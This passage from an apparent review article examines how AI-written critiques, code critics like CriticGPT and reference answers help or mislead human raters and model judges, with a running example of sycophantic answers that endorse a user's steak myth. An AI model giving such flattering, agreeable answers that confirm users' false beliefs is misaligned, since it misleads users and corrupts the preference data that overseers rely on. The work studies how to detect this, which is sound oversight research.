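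The finding is stronger than it looks, because only the second method has humans help sort good critiques from bad ones. This help probably explains why critiques instead did better than the model's own probabilities on two artificial tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering sets of reading questions.

Another test used the pairs of honest and misleading summaries without human judges. The probability the model gave that a summary was flawed was a more reliable guide to which summary was honest than the helpfulness score of the model's best critique, no matter how many critiques it could choose from.

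Some of the gap may come from knowledge that can't be put into a critique. The researchers suggest that a model might recognise a contractor's style and have learned that this person's summaries tend to contain errors. The model would then have good reason to expect a flaw without having found one.

Because of this gap, a rater who sees only critiques can't take a list of trivial objections as a sign that an answer is otherwise sound. In one published sample, the model gave a summary of a speech about human rights a 51% probability of being flawed, but all five of its distinct critiques were about the spelling of "principals". They would not have alerted a rater to any deeper problem in the summary. In the steak case, a critic might give the praising answer a 90% probability of being flawed, yet write only that it is too long.

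Developers could also show raters the probability. The rater in the steak case would then know that something might be wrong, and might look more closely. But she can't check a bare number the way she can check a stated reason, so she would have to trust it or ignore it, and it could sway her even when it was wrong.

Newer models can still choose the better answer without identifying what is wrong with the other. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested AI judges, models that choose the better of two answers and give a reason. On a difficult set of 245 items, they had another model check whether the reason given for each correct verdict identified the relevant error. It did for 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts but only 44.4% of those by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. A rater who saw only Flash's reasons would often get little help from them, even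 when Flash had chosen correctly. *Critique-RL* (2025) also separates the two skills in training, first teaching a critic to detect errors and then to suggest useful corrections.

### An easy task and a shared pool of raters

Saunders and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept and list several limits. The task was not hard, and OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), acknowledges that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Unassisted raters could have found the planted flaws by reading the passage closely. The critiques may have helped mainly by making up for hurried reading, in which case they might not help with errors that raters cannot detect even with care. Critiques might instead help more on harder tasks, where raters have more to gain, and the experiment does not settle which is true.

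The experiment also lacked firm ground truth. Contractors decided what counted as a valid critique, and they may have trusted a smooth summary too much or accepted nit-picking. The planted flaws were only a partial exception, since the person who planted a flaw also decided whether others had found it. Contractors agreed with each other about 75% of the time, whether they were choosing the better of two critiques or the better of two summaries. This weakens the hope that critiques are easier to judge than answers.

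The critic also learned from the same pool of contractors who later served as raters. The researchers describe this as using a model to make the contractors more careful in their work. A critic that imitates a group's best work can help its members apply standards they already hold, but it is unlikely to raise an objection that none of them would have considered. If everyone in the pool believed the steak myth, their critiques would not have taught the model to object to it, although the model might still have learned from its pretraining text that the myth is false.

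### From misleading summaries to agreeable answers

A misleading summary written by a contractor resembles an agreeable wrong answer from a model trained on approval, in that both read well but contain an error the rater may not notice. A specific critique can point the rater to the error, and the silver bus example shows that this can change a rating.

But the raters in OpenAI's experiment could settle most disputes by checking the passage in front of them. Someone judging the steak answers has no such text and must rely on her own knowledge or the critic's word. She may also have believed the myth for years, whereas the raters were unlikely to have any prior belief about where Andrew Birkin lived. A one-line critique that is easy to confirm in a passage may be much less persuasive when it contradicts something she already believes.

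Unlike the steak answers, the misleading summaries gave raters no social reason to excuse an error, because there was no user to please and the raters' whole job was to find faults. Even without a social motive, though, a rater can list a fault and still not lower the score for it. In one of the samples, a summary stated that soldiers had taken a girl's mother when they had taken her father. The assisted rater adopted the critic's correction, classed the error as critical, and gave the summary 7 out of 7. This was probably a slip, but it would have counted as a success in an experiment that measured only the faults found.

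## CriticGPT: critiques for people reviewing code

Two years after the experiment with summaries, another OpenAI team tried critiques on a harder task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out bugs, and gave its critiques to contractors who already rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They chose code partly because people can judge more objectively whether a program has a bug than whether a conversation went well.

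### Planting bugs and rating critiques

The contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, a user wants a function that makes a list of n empty lists. The original code makes n separate lists. The altered code makes one list and refers to it n times, so anything the user later adds to one list appears in all of them.

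The researchers also wanted the bugs to be hard for a model to find. They let contractors run an existing critic on the altered code and asked them to check that the critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They did not strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably subtler.

Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from her own description of the bug. She scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it found the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it included a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or a problem that did not exist. She also scored how concise it was and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, though they sometimes found a model's more helpful.

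The separate scores were needed because a critique can be right about one thing and wrong about another. In a published sample, a user asks for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly flags that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would pass too. But it also wrongly flags the function's read-only file access as a possible security risk.

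Saunders and colleagues planted flaws to test their critic. CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs as well as tested on them, because a contractor rating critiques then knew of at least one real bug in the code. With unaltered code, she might be unable to check an obscure objection, or might miss the same bug the critic missed. Contractors also agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

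### Training the critic

A reward model was trained to predict the contractors' overall ratings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly, much as in the training of ChatGPT. Because this method rewards critiques that contractors approve of, the critic can learn to write agreeable critiques, the same problem it is supposed to correct. The planted bug only limits this risk, since the contractor still has to judge every other comment in the critique on her own.

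A later code critic avoids the problem by learning from the results of running the code instead of from people's approval. However, *ExecuCritic* (2026) acknowledges that this method needs an executable test for each training prompt. The method therefore can't be used on prompts that have no such test, such as a question about searing steak.

McAleese and colleagues added a search step to control how many problems CriticGPT raised. They made the model begin a comment by quoting part of the code, and sampled four ways of continuing. The reward model scored these, the two best went forward, and the model tried four further comments on each. After four rounds they had 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

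reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with four comments scores 0.7. A bonus of 0.1 for each passage commented on puts the short critique ahead, 1.2 to 1.1, while a bonus of 0.2 puts the long one ahead, 1.5 to 1.4. The standard setting produced about four comments per critique.

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for raters. To find out, they would have had to collect preference data and train a chatbot separately at each setting, which was too expensive.

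### The reviewers and the code

The code reviewers put much more effort into checking than someone casting a quick vote between two answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each item. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of the time.

The researchers tested reviews on two sets of code, one with planted bugs and one with natural bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes. The natural bugs came from answers that an earlier rater had given a low score, naming a clear fault. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. The natural ones were more realistic, but a person had already caught all of them. Neither set represents the natural errors that raters overlook, which are the ones they most need help with.

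Other contractors from the same pool then judged the reviews. They could see the description of the known bug, did not know who or what had written each review, and never judged their own.

### What the critic added

McAleese and colleagues give these preference rates for natural bugs:

| Comparison | Share preferring the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unassisted reviewer | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
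| Assisted reviewer against an unassisted one | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write critiques | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The more usual 95% interval would be nearly twice as wide, roughly 56 to 65% for the assisted reviewers, and would still exclude an even split. On planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

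OpenAI announced the results in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), writing that people with help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that the contractors preferred the assisted review in about 60% of comparisons, not that assisted reviewers found 60% more bugs or judged 60% of answers correctly.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the unassisted reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. They add that some people could surely do better than the models, but that these reviewers were typical of the contractors who supplied ChatGPT's training data.

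On both sets of code, reviewers wrote substantially more complete reviews with CriticGPT than without it, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unassisted reviewers. The reviewers therefore helped by removing false alarms. For a given level of completeness, a reviewer and CriticGPT together made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone, however the researchers adjusted it.

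The comparison with unassisted reviewers also shows some over-reliance on the critic. Assisted reviewers included some bugs the critic had invented, which they would have left out if they had checked each comment perfectly. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers, its word for these raters, sometimes label an answer wrongly after seeing an invented problem, but gives no rate. Without that rate, we can't use the formula for assisted accuracy to work out whether the gains outweighed the losses.

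The bug-detection results also complicate the earlier finding that a model may detect a flaw it cannot describe. McAleese and colleagues trained separate classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A developer who showed critiques only when a classifier flagged the code would therefore have withheld many useful ones.

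### Keeping, deleting and adding comments

For reviewers who had help, the researchers put the critique into the response box as a draft that the reviewers could edit, cut or extend. Reviewers often kept comments unchanged or deleted them. They less often reworded comments or added their own.

Reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments, which is good evidence that they did not simply submit what they received. They seldom added comments of their own, even when CriticGPT had missed a bug. This is probably why the team's critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's alone.

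We can't tell from these counts whether the draft critique discouraged people from searching. A reviewer may have added nothing because the draft already contained everything she would have found, or because it looked finished. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask for her own list of problems before showing her the draft. They would then see which of her findings the draft would have replaced, and whether she abandoned any correct ones.

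A controlled experiment with professional developers suggests that a ready-made review narrows reviewers' search for problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 quality issues in 12 small programs and compared 72 reviews by 29 people. A third of the reviews started without a ready-made review, a third from a GPT-4 review, and a third from a review that covered every planted issue. The researchers had prepared the complete reviews themselves but told participants they were automatic.

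Developers who started from GPT-4's review found a median of 50% of the planted issues, the same as those who started from scratch. GPT-4's reviews had already named 42% on average, so the developers found few others themselves. They kept most of GPT-4's issues, 7.1 of 8.8 on average, and concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned. Together, the unassisted reviews covered 484 different lines, while those based on GPT-4's reviews covered 371.

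The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted issue is close to zero, but the experiment was small, and the margin of error runs from about halving the odds to about doubling them. It could have missed a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Developers reported more issues in total with GPT-4's help, but two independent developers rated the issues GPT-4 had added as less severe than the planted ones.

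When the supplied review was complete, developers usually reported all of the planted issues. This shows how much a good review can help, but participants also had little reason to reject anything, since no group received a review made up of false alarms.

The two experiments differ on whether AI critiques help people find more bugs, possibly because the critiques differed in quality. CriticGPT was specially trained and caught more planted bugs than the human reviewers did. Tufano and colleagues used GPT-4 with a one-sentence prompt, and it missed more than half of the bugs. In both experiments, people seldom found many bugs beyond those in the critique.

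### Choosing the correct solution

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues report a test that is closer than bug finding to the task that produces preference data. They took hard competition-style programming problems and collected pairs of solutions in which one passed the automatic tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Some also saw a critique of each solution.

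The critiques did not help significantly. Accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, with or without them. The researchers suspect the critics were at a disadvantage, because the researchers had found these pairs by sampling a very large number of solutions, while each critic wrote only one critique per solution. The critics mostly failed to spot the bug.

This is weak evidence about CriticGPT itself, because the researchers used an early critic without the search step. But tests had already established which solution was right, so no one had to judge whether a critique seemed good. Saunders and colleagues also found a clearer benefit for listing faults than for comparing answers. Both results fit the possibility that critiques improve a written review more readily than they improve a choice between answers.

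### A second look at "flawless" answers

The researchers also ran CriticGPT, this time without the search step, on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's real training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with code, although CriticGPT had been trained mainly on code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

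The 24% covers only "flawless" answers to which CriticGPT had already objected, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't mean that critiques quadrupled the number of errors found. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers and CriticGPT objects to 250. If contractors mark down 24% of those, that makes 60 answers, or 6% of the whole set, the same share as in the second reading without critiques. If CriticGPT objects to 600, contractors mark down 144, or 14.4%. McAleese and colleagues do not report how often CriticGPT objected, so we can't tell how many more errors the critiques uncovered across the whole set.

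The critic may have been good at picking out suspicious answers, which would help developers choose answers to send for a second review. If so, unassisted contractors would probably also have marked down more than 6% of the answers it picked. The gap would then come from both the choice of answers to recheck and what the critique told the rater.

The critique may also have swayed the contractor, who saw a specific objection to an answer and had to say whether it mattered. She may have marked down some sound answers because of problems the critic had invented. McAleese and colleagues say that the critic identified hundreds of errors in this data, but the people who judged what counted as an error had read the critiques.

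Still, in 76% of cases contractors either rejected the objection or thought it too minor to lower the rating substantially, so they were not simply marking answers down whenever a complaint sounded serious. This figure does not show how often they were right to lower the rating in the other 24%.

A fairer test would take only the answers the critic objected to and randomly assign them to contractors who see the critique or contractors who don't. Experts would then decide which answers were flawed. Adding some sound answers with deliberately false critiques would directly measure over-reliance on the critic.

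This data would be especially valuable for studying validation bias, because ordinary conversations include users who state false beliefs. If a rater had called the steak answer that offered praise flawless, CriticGPT might have objected and a second rater might have changed the score. The published results don't separate such cases from other errors, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

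### What a consistent bias would do

McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better training data. They warn, however, that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that biases that are consistent across labels could make training worse.

A critic's errors are most dangerous when they are consistent. Suppose raters choose correctly 80% of the time and their errors are scattered. The reward model learns to score correct answers about 1.39 higher than wrong ones (the natural logarithm of 80/20). If tired raters made more scattered errors and accuracy fell to 70%, the gap would shrink to 0.85, but correct answers would still score higher. If instead a critic regularly misjudges one kind of question, and raters who follow it choose correctly only 40% of the time there, the gap on those questions becomes −0.41, and training pushes the chatbot toward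 the wrong answers. Overall accuracy might hardly change if such questions are rare. Asking more raters would not help, since they would all see critiques with the same fault.

In the study, the version of CriticGPT without the search step learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT. Contractors who plant bugs in code may seldom plant an error that consists of agreeing with the user, so a critic trained on their work might also learn not to flag such agreement.

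The main results also provide only limited evidence about raters' bias toward agreeable answers, because the researchers kept only the largest block of code in each answer and discarded the surrounding text. Suppose a user writes that her loop is correct and asks only for a faster version, but the loop skips the last item. A sycophantic answer would praise the loop and return a faster one with the same fault. A critic could still find the skipped item in the code, but neither it nor the reviewer would see the praise, which might have led a rater to excuse the fault.

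The code in the study was also short, and most bugs could be pointed out in one place. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread over many lines. They say CriticGPT's rate of nitpicks and invented bugs remained quite high.

### From raters to working programmers

OpenAI said in 2024 that it was starting to build models like CriticGPT into its rating process. Some of its staff later wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) that CriticGPT was made for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They describe a successor for programmers that can search a whole code base and run the code. It automatically reviews every change that OpenAI's engineers propose, though it does not comment on all of them. By October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

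The successor favours fewer false alarms over finding every bug. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have a high expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, any comment takes ten minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The average comment then saves 26 minutes if 70% of comments are correct, but loses 6 minutes if only 30% are. For a rater, the worst result of a false alarm may be a wrong entry in the preference data, which might go unnoticed.

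Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from automated checks when training a model to write code, where missing a mistake matters more. Critiques for raters fall between the two uses because they influence training, but a person with limited patience has to read them first.

Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. These figures suggest that people find it useful, but they don't measure its accuracy, because a programmer may make a needless change to satisfy the tool or ignore a correct warning. There is also no comparison with similar programmers who worked without it. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

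Other recent studies have also asked developers what they think of AI reviews more often than measured how well developers judge code with them. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight experts assessed model-written reviews of ten pieces of the company's code and complained of comments that were wrong, irrelevant or wordy. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of research papers. One of them thought the human reviewers were very good and the AI was better only at checking the code. Such remarks suggest where a critic might help a rater, but the scientists were judging the reviews rather than using them to reach their own verdicts.

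At least some of the people who rate ChatGPT's answers are forbidden to use their own AI tools for the work. In September 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that contractors had been fired for doing so. The ban also applies to those who audit other contractors' work. On one project, contractors score replies for sycophancy, among other things. The ban shows that the companies involved want human judgment that is independent of a model's, but it covers only tools that contractors bring themselves, so we cannot tell from it whether OpenAI supplies critiques of its own.

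One way to protect that independence is to show the critique later. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an automated review only after the developer has submitted her own comments. Developers may not welcome the delay. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that presented its review at the start and one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred to have the review first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

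## Reference answers shown to raters and automated judges

Machine translation researchers have long given human raters a reference translation to score against. A rater who reads only English can judge an English translation of a Chinese news story by comparing it with a human translation, so many more people can do the work. But raters may reward similarity to the reference, which is known as reference bias. They may then score a good translation too low because it is worded differently, or a poor one too high because it uses similar wording.

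Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether references bias raters by giving groups of raters the same machine translations but different human translations as the reference. Raters who shared a reference agreed with one another more than raters who had different ones, although the choice of reference should have mattered little if they were judging only translation quality. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biased the raters.

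Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) disputed this in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, arguing that errors in the earlier analysis put its conclusion in doubt. They collected new scores from crowd workers, screened out careless workers, and found no significant evidence of reference bias.

The two studies' findings may differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Fomicheva and Specia asked whether changing the reference changes the scores. This can happen for a good reason, since two translators may read an ambiguous phrase differently and so give raters different information about its meaning. Ma and colleagues asked whether raters favour translations that merely resemble the reference on the surface. A reference might shift many individual scores without favouring any one translation system, because the shifts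 could cancel out over many sentences. Small differences in agreement are also hard to interpret when raters are inconsistent. But a non-significant result doesn't show that the bias is absent, so a moderate preference for familiar wording remains possible.

### Agreement among raters who know the bug

McAleese and colleagues' work on code critiques also suggests that a reference makes raters more consistent. Their contractors scored critiques of code with a planted bug and had a description of that bug. The contractors agreed far more on whether a critique mentioned the bug than on whether the critique was thorough, contained a nitpick or invented a problem.

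Contractors also agreed clearly more about which of two critiques was better when the code had a planted bug and they were given a description of it. Agreement was low for critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code that had earned poor ratings, where they had no bug description. The kind of code may also explain the difference, because a planted bug is a definite fault in one known place, while poorly rated code may have several faults or none that anyone has identified. To isolate the effect of the description, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the raters judging the same code.

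Higher agreement among raters who see a reference answer would not prove higher accuracy. Suppose that unassisted raters choose the better of two answers 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. If they all see a reference and follow it 95% of the time, agreement rises to 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, whether or not the reference is right. Accuracy rises to 86% if the reference supports the better answer in 90% of pairs, but falls to 59% if it does so in only 60%.

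*Beyond Case Law*, a test of legal question answering from 2026, shows how consistent people can be with good references. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had two of its authors grade GPT-4o's answers with the official answer and the relevant legal documents in front of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

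The human labels marked 72% of the answers as correct. If each grader marked that share correct, they would agree on about 60% of the answers by chance, and a kappa of 0.88 would mean that they agreed on about 95%. The paper says the references and documents made reliable grading possible without specialised legal training. It had no comparison group that graded without them, so the kappa cannot show how much they helped.

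### Model judges with and without a reference

The more direct comparisons of judging with and without references use language models as judges, so their results apply to human raters only by analogy. People get tired of reading, unlike models, and may rely on a reference more or less than a model would.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) built a test from questions where correctness matters more than style. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or unclear. The markers had to mark an answer incorrect if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of cases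 without a clear verdict and asked five of the models to judge the rest.

All five judges agreed more closely with the human markers when given a reference written by a person. A small model with a reference could judge better than the much larger GPT-4o without one. Without a correct reference, judges did well mainly on questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o chose between two answers using its own answer as the reference, its kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong.

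The researchers also varied the reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with the human markers |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 ± 0.06 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 ± 0.07 |
| Taken at random from another question | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| None | 0.46 ± 0.08 |
| A person's reference, edited to be wrong | 0.21 ± 0.06 |

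The checked GPT-4o references did nearly as well as the human ones, so a reference's correctness seems to matter more than who wrote it. If so, developers could save money by having a model draft the references and paying experts only to check them.

These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the human markers had the same written references when they decided which answers were correct. If a reference contained an error, a judge that followed it would agree with markers who had also followed it. The questions were also designed to have unambiguous answers, which is the easiest case for a reference.

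One of the finance questions shows how a reference answer can expose an error made by agreeing with the user. Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end. The question asks how the lease affects her accounts for 2023. Suppose a user adds that she recorded an expense of $3,000 because Abigail paid that amount in 2023, and asks for confirmation. One answer confirms the figure and praises the user for keeping it simple, while another says the figure is too low.

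A rater who knows no accounting might find the first answer sensible. The reference spreads the total cost of $21,000 evenly over two years, which gives $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months from April to December. From this she can see that the first answer is wrong by $4,875, and she can follow the working to see why. If she already knew the figure was wrong but preferred the friendlier answer, she would learn nothing from the reference.

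### When the reference is wrong

The edited references in the table kept the style of the originals but changed the final answer, and judges did far worse with them than with no reference. In the first version of their paper, Krumdick and colleagues report that judges given a wrong reference rarely accepted wrong answers but very often rejected correct ones. An irrelevant reference didn't have this effect, probably because a judge can easily see that it belongs to another question.

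A wrong reference could do more harm when an answer's error agrees with what the user already believes. In the finance test, an incorrect answer seldom contained the same mistake as the altered reference, so judges still rejected it. But if the error is a popular misconception, the person who writes the reference may believe it too. If the reference for the steak question stated that searing seals in the juices, it would make the correction look wrong and the answer that praises the tip look right. A rater who trusted the reference would choose the wrong answer, even if she had previously known the claim was false.

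Such mistakes occur in references that people rely on. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked these answers and found that 15 had a wrong result or reached the right one by invalid reasoning. They rewrote them before running their own test.

Krumdick and colleagues saw cases in which a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and graded the answer correctly anyway. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) treats this as a failure, arguing that a judge told to grade by a reference should do so even when its own answer would differ. It swapped reference answers and found that model judges often did not grade by the reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training.

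Each view makes sense for a different purpose. A company may need answers graded by its current price list, even if the judge remembers last year's prices. But a reference can't correct a rater's misconception if the rater resists it, and someone who has always believed that searing meat seals in the juices has a reason to distrust a correct reference. Neither paper shows how often people would reject a correct reference for this reason. Giving raters the source behind a reference might help them decide when to accept it over their own belief.

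### When several answers are good

A correct reference can still mislead if it is only one of many good answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on news summaries whose errors people had already marked. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, asked it to find the faulty sentences, and changed only the material supplied with each summary. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences the judge flags and the share of correct sentences it leaves alone, so 0.5 is chance.

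| What the judge saw with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| A person's summary of the same article | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the person's summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The reference did not help by itself, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated true sentences as unsupported when the reference summary left out the facts they stated. They suspect the judge relied on the reference even when it had the article because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, though they did not test this explanation.

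On factual questions with a single correct answer, the same judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with background text that contained the answer, and 0.645 with neither. Part of the gain from the reference is mechanical, since a correct answer to such a question largely repeats it. But the judge also caught slightly more of the false answers with the reference (88%) than with the background text (85%).

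These results come from one model and one collection of each kind, in a preprint from the company Hosho. In the summary test, another model also decided which of the judge's complaints matched a marked error. Repeat runs gave almost the same scores, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance, but another judge might behave differently. People might do the same when they are short of time, which would make a reference risky for long answers that can be good in many ways.

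The steak answers lie between these two cases. Whether searing holds in the juices has one right answer, but a good reply can cover much more. If the correcting answer also advises letting the meat rest, and the reference doesn't mention resting, a hasty rater may count the advice against that answer. The answer that only praises the tip is less exposed to this mistake because it contains less that could be missing from the reference.

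### What counts as matching

Some researchers try to avoid this through their instructions to judges. In *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of questions about company filings, the prompt tells the model judge that it cannot verify additional information from the reference alone, so it should penalise answers for contradicting the reference but not for adding to it. An answer must still cover all the key points to count as correct.

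That rule would protect the advice about resting the meat, but it would also protect a falsehood that the reference doesn't address. Suppose an answer corrects the user about searing but agrees with her other belief, that a seared steak keeps for a week without refrigeration. A reference that covers only juices does not contradict this. A reference meant to catch agreeable errors therefore needs to address every important false belief in the user's message, not only the one the question is about.

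Vague answers are also hard to grade. Under the guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), human graders accept an answer that means the same as any one of several references, even if it adds other correct information. But they must reject an answer that is less specific than the reference, such as "December" for "December 20". In *Beyond Case Law*, the model judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, and nearly all the disagreements were over answers that the people accepted and the model rejected. The paper explains that the model may reject an answer that is consistent with the reference but not specific enough. Raters judging answers to a user who holds a misconception would also need a rule for vague answers, because one like "searing is a popular technique, and many cooks swear by it" does not contradict the reference but leaves the user's mistake uncorrected.

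Instructions can also invite raters to reward wording. The judge's prompt in *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), which compares ways of giving legal documents to a model, asks for the answer "closer to the reference". It does put correct facts such as names, dates and amounts first, and warns against preferring longer or more confident answers. Without such guidance, a rater might take "closer" to mean closer in phrasing. Take this reference and two possible answers:

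- *Reference:* Searing browns the meat and adds flavour. It does not keep the juices in.
- *Agreeing answer:* Searing browns the meat and adds flavour, and it does keep the juices in.
- *Correcting answer:* The crust isn't watertight, so moisture still escapes. What you gain is taste.

The agreeing answer repeats nearly every word of the reference but reverses its point. Krumdick and colleagues tested several automatic measures that score an answer by the words it shares with a reference. Given a human-written reference, even their weakest model judge picked the correct answer more reliably than any of these measures. People read for meaning, so they would probably spot the missing "not" here, but they might miss a similar reversal in a long answer that copies the reference's structure and vocabulary.

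One way to check for this problem is to plant answers whose proper score is known. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, has its three model judges score the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts of the case. The solution to a different case has the style of a good answer but the wrong content, so a high score for it would suggest that a judge is rewarding style. The same controls would work with human raters, and a fourth, a reference answer reworded to endorse the user's mistake, could test for bias toward agreeable errors.

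### A quarrel with no reference answer

In some conversations, no single reference answer could cover every good response. Suppose a user writes that she stopped taking her sister's calls after her sister missed her birthday dinner, and asks whether she was right. One good answer acknowledges that she is hurt and suggests calling back. Another asks whether this has happened before. A third might support some distance if she has described years of similar treatment. If the reference recommended calling back, raters could mark down the other two, although either may suit her better.

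Agreement can still be a mistake here. If the user adds that her sister stayed away on purpose to humiliate her, an answer that treats this as fact endorses a claim for which the user has given no evidence. A rater can recognise that without knowing what the sister intended. To do so, the rater needs a statement of what is and isn't known, and a rule that an answer should not confirm more than that.

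For their study of preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues developed Meta's method for grading sycophancy, which uses a language model they call a reference-informed grader. Its reference is a label for the user's claim, not a model answer to copy. The grader works in two steps.

The grader first gives the claim one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. The "unverifiable" label covers personal experiences that no one else can confirm. In the quarrel, the user's hurt would probably be unverifiable and her claim about her sister's motive unsupported. The grader then classifies how the answer responded to the claim: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation or explicit validation.

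The two labels together determine whether an answer is flagged for inappropriate agreement, and the researchers counted these flags in the preference data. If an answer strongly challenges a valid claim, the grader records a separate fault, inappropriate pushback. When a message contains several claims, the most serious failure decides the result, so correcting a trivial belief does not make up for endorsing a dangerous one.

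The researchers compared the grader's verdicts with people's in two rounds. In the first, three of the researchers labelled 299 prompt-answer pairs, discussed their disagreements and then finalised their individual labels. The grader matched the majority label on 275 pairs (92%). In the second, it matched the agreed verdict of five experts on 92.9% of 99 examples. These came from a hand-picked collection of 126; the other 27 served as demonstrations in the grader's prompt.

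The second round had so few examples that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The remaining errors also matter because the grader found only small differences between preferred and rejected answers. Random errors would mostly obscure such a difference, but consistently misreading warm answers as endorsement could create one.

These figures, too, are for a model acting as the judge. They show that it can usually reproduce the labels of a few careful people, but not whether human raters would choose better with its help. Developers could ask human raters to follow the same two steps, first recording whether the user's claim is true and then judging how each answer dealt with it. If a rater labelled the claim false but voted for the answer that endorsed it, she did not do so out of ignorance. A rater who shared the user's misconception would label the claim true,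 so she would need a reference for the first step.

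## Retrieved passages against written explanations in claim checking

Only someone who knows the truth can write a reference answer. Without one, developers can still show raters passages from the web or a model's explanation of why a claim is true or false. Si, Goyal and colleagues compared these two kinds of help in a study of 80 crowd workers, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023).

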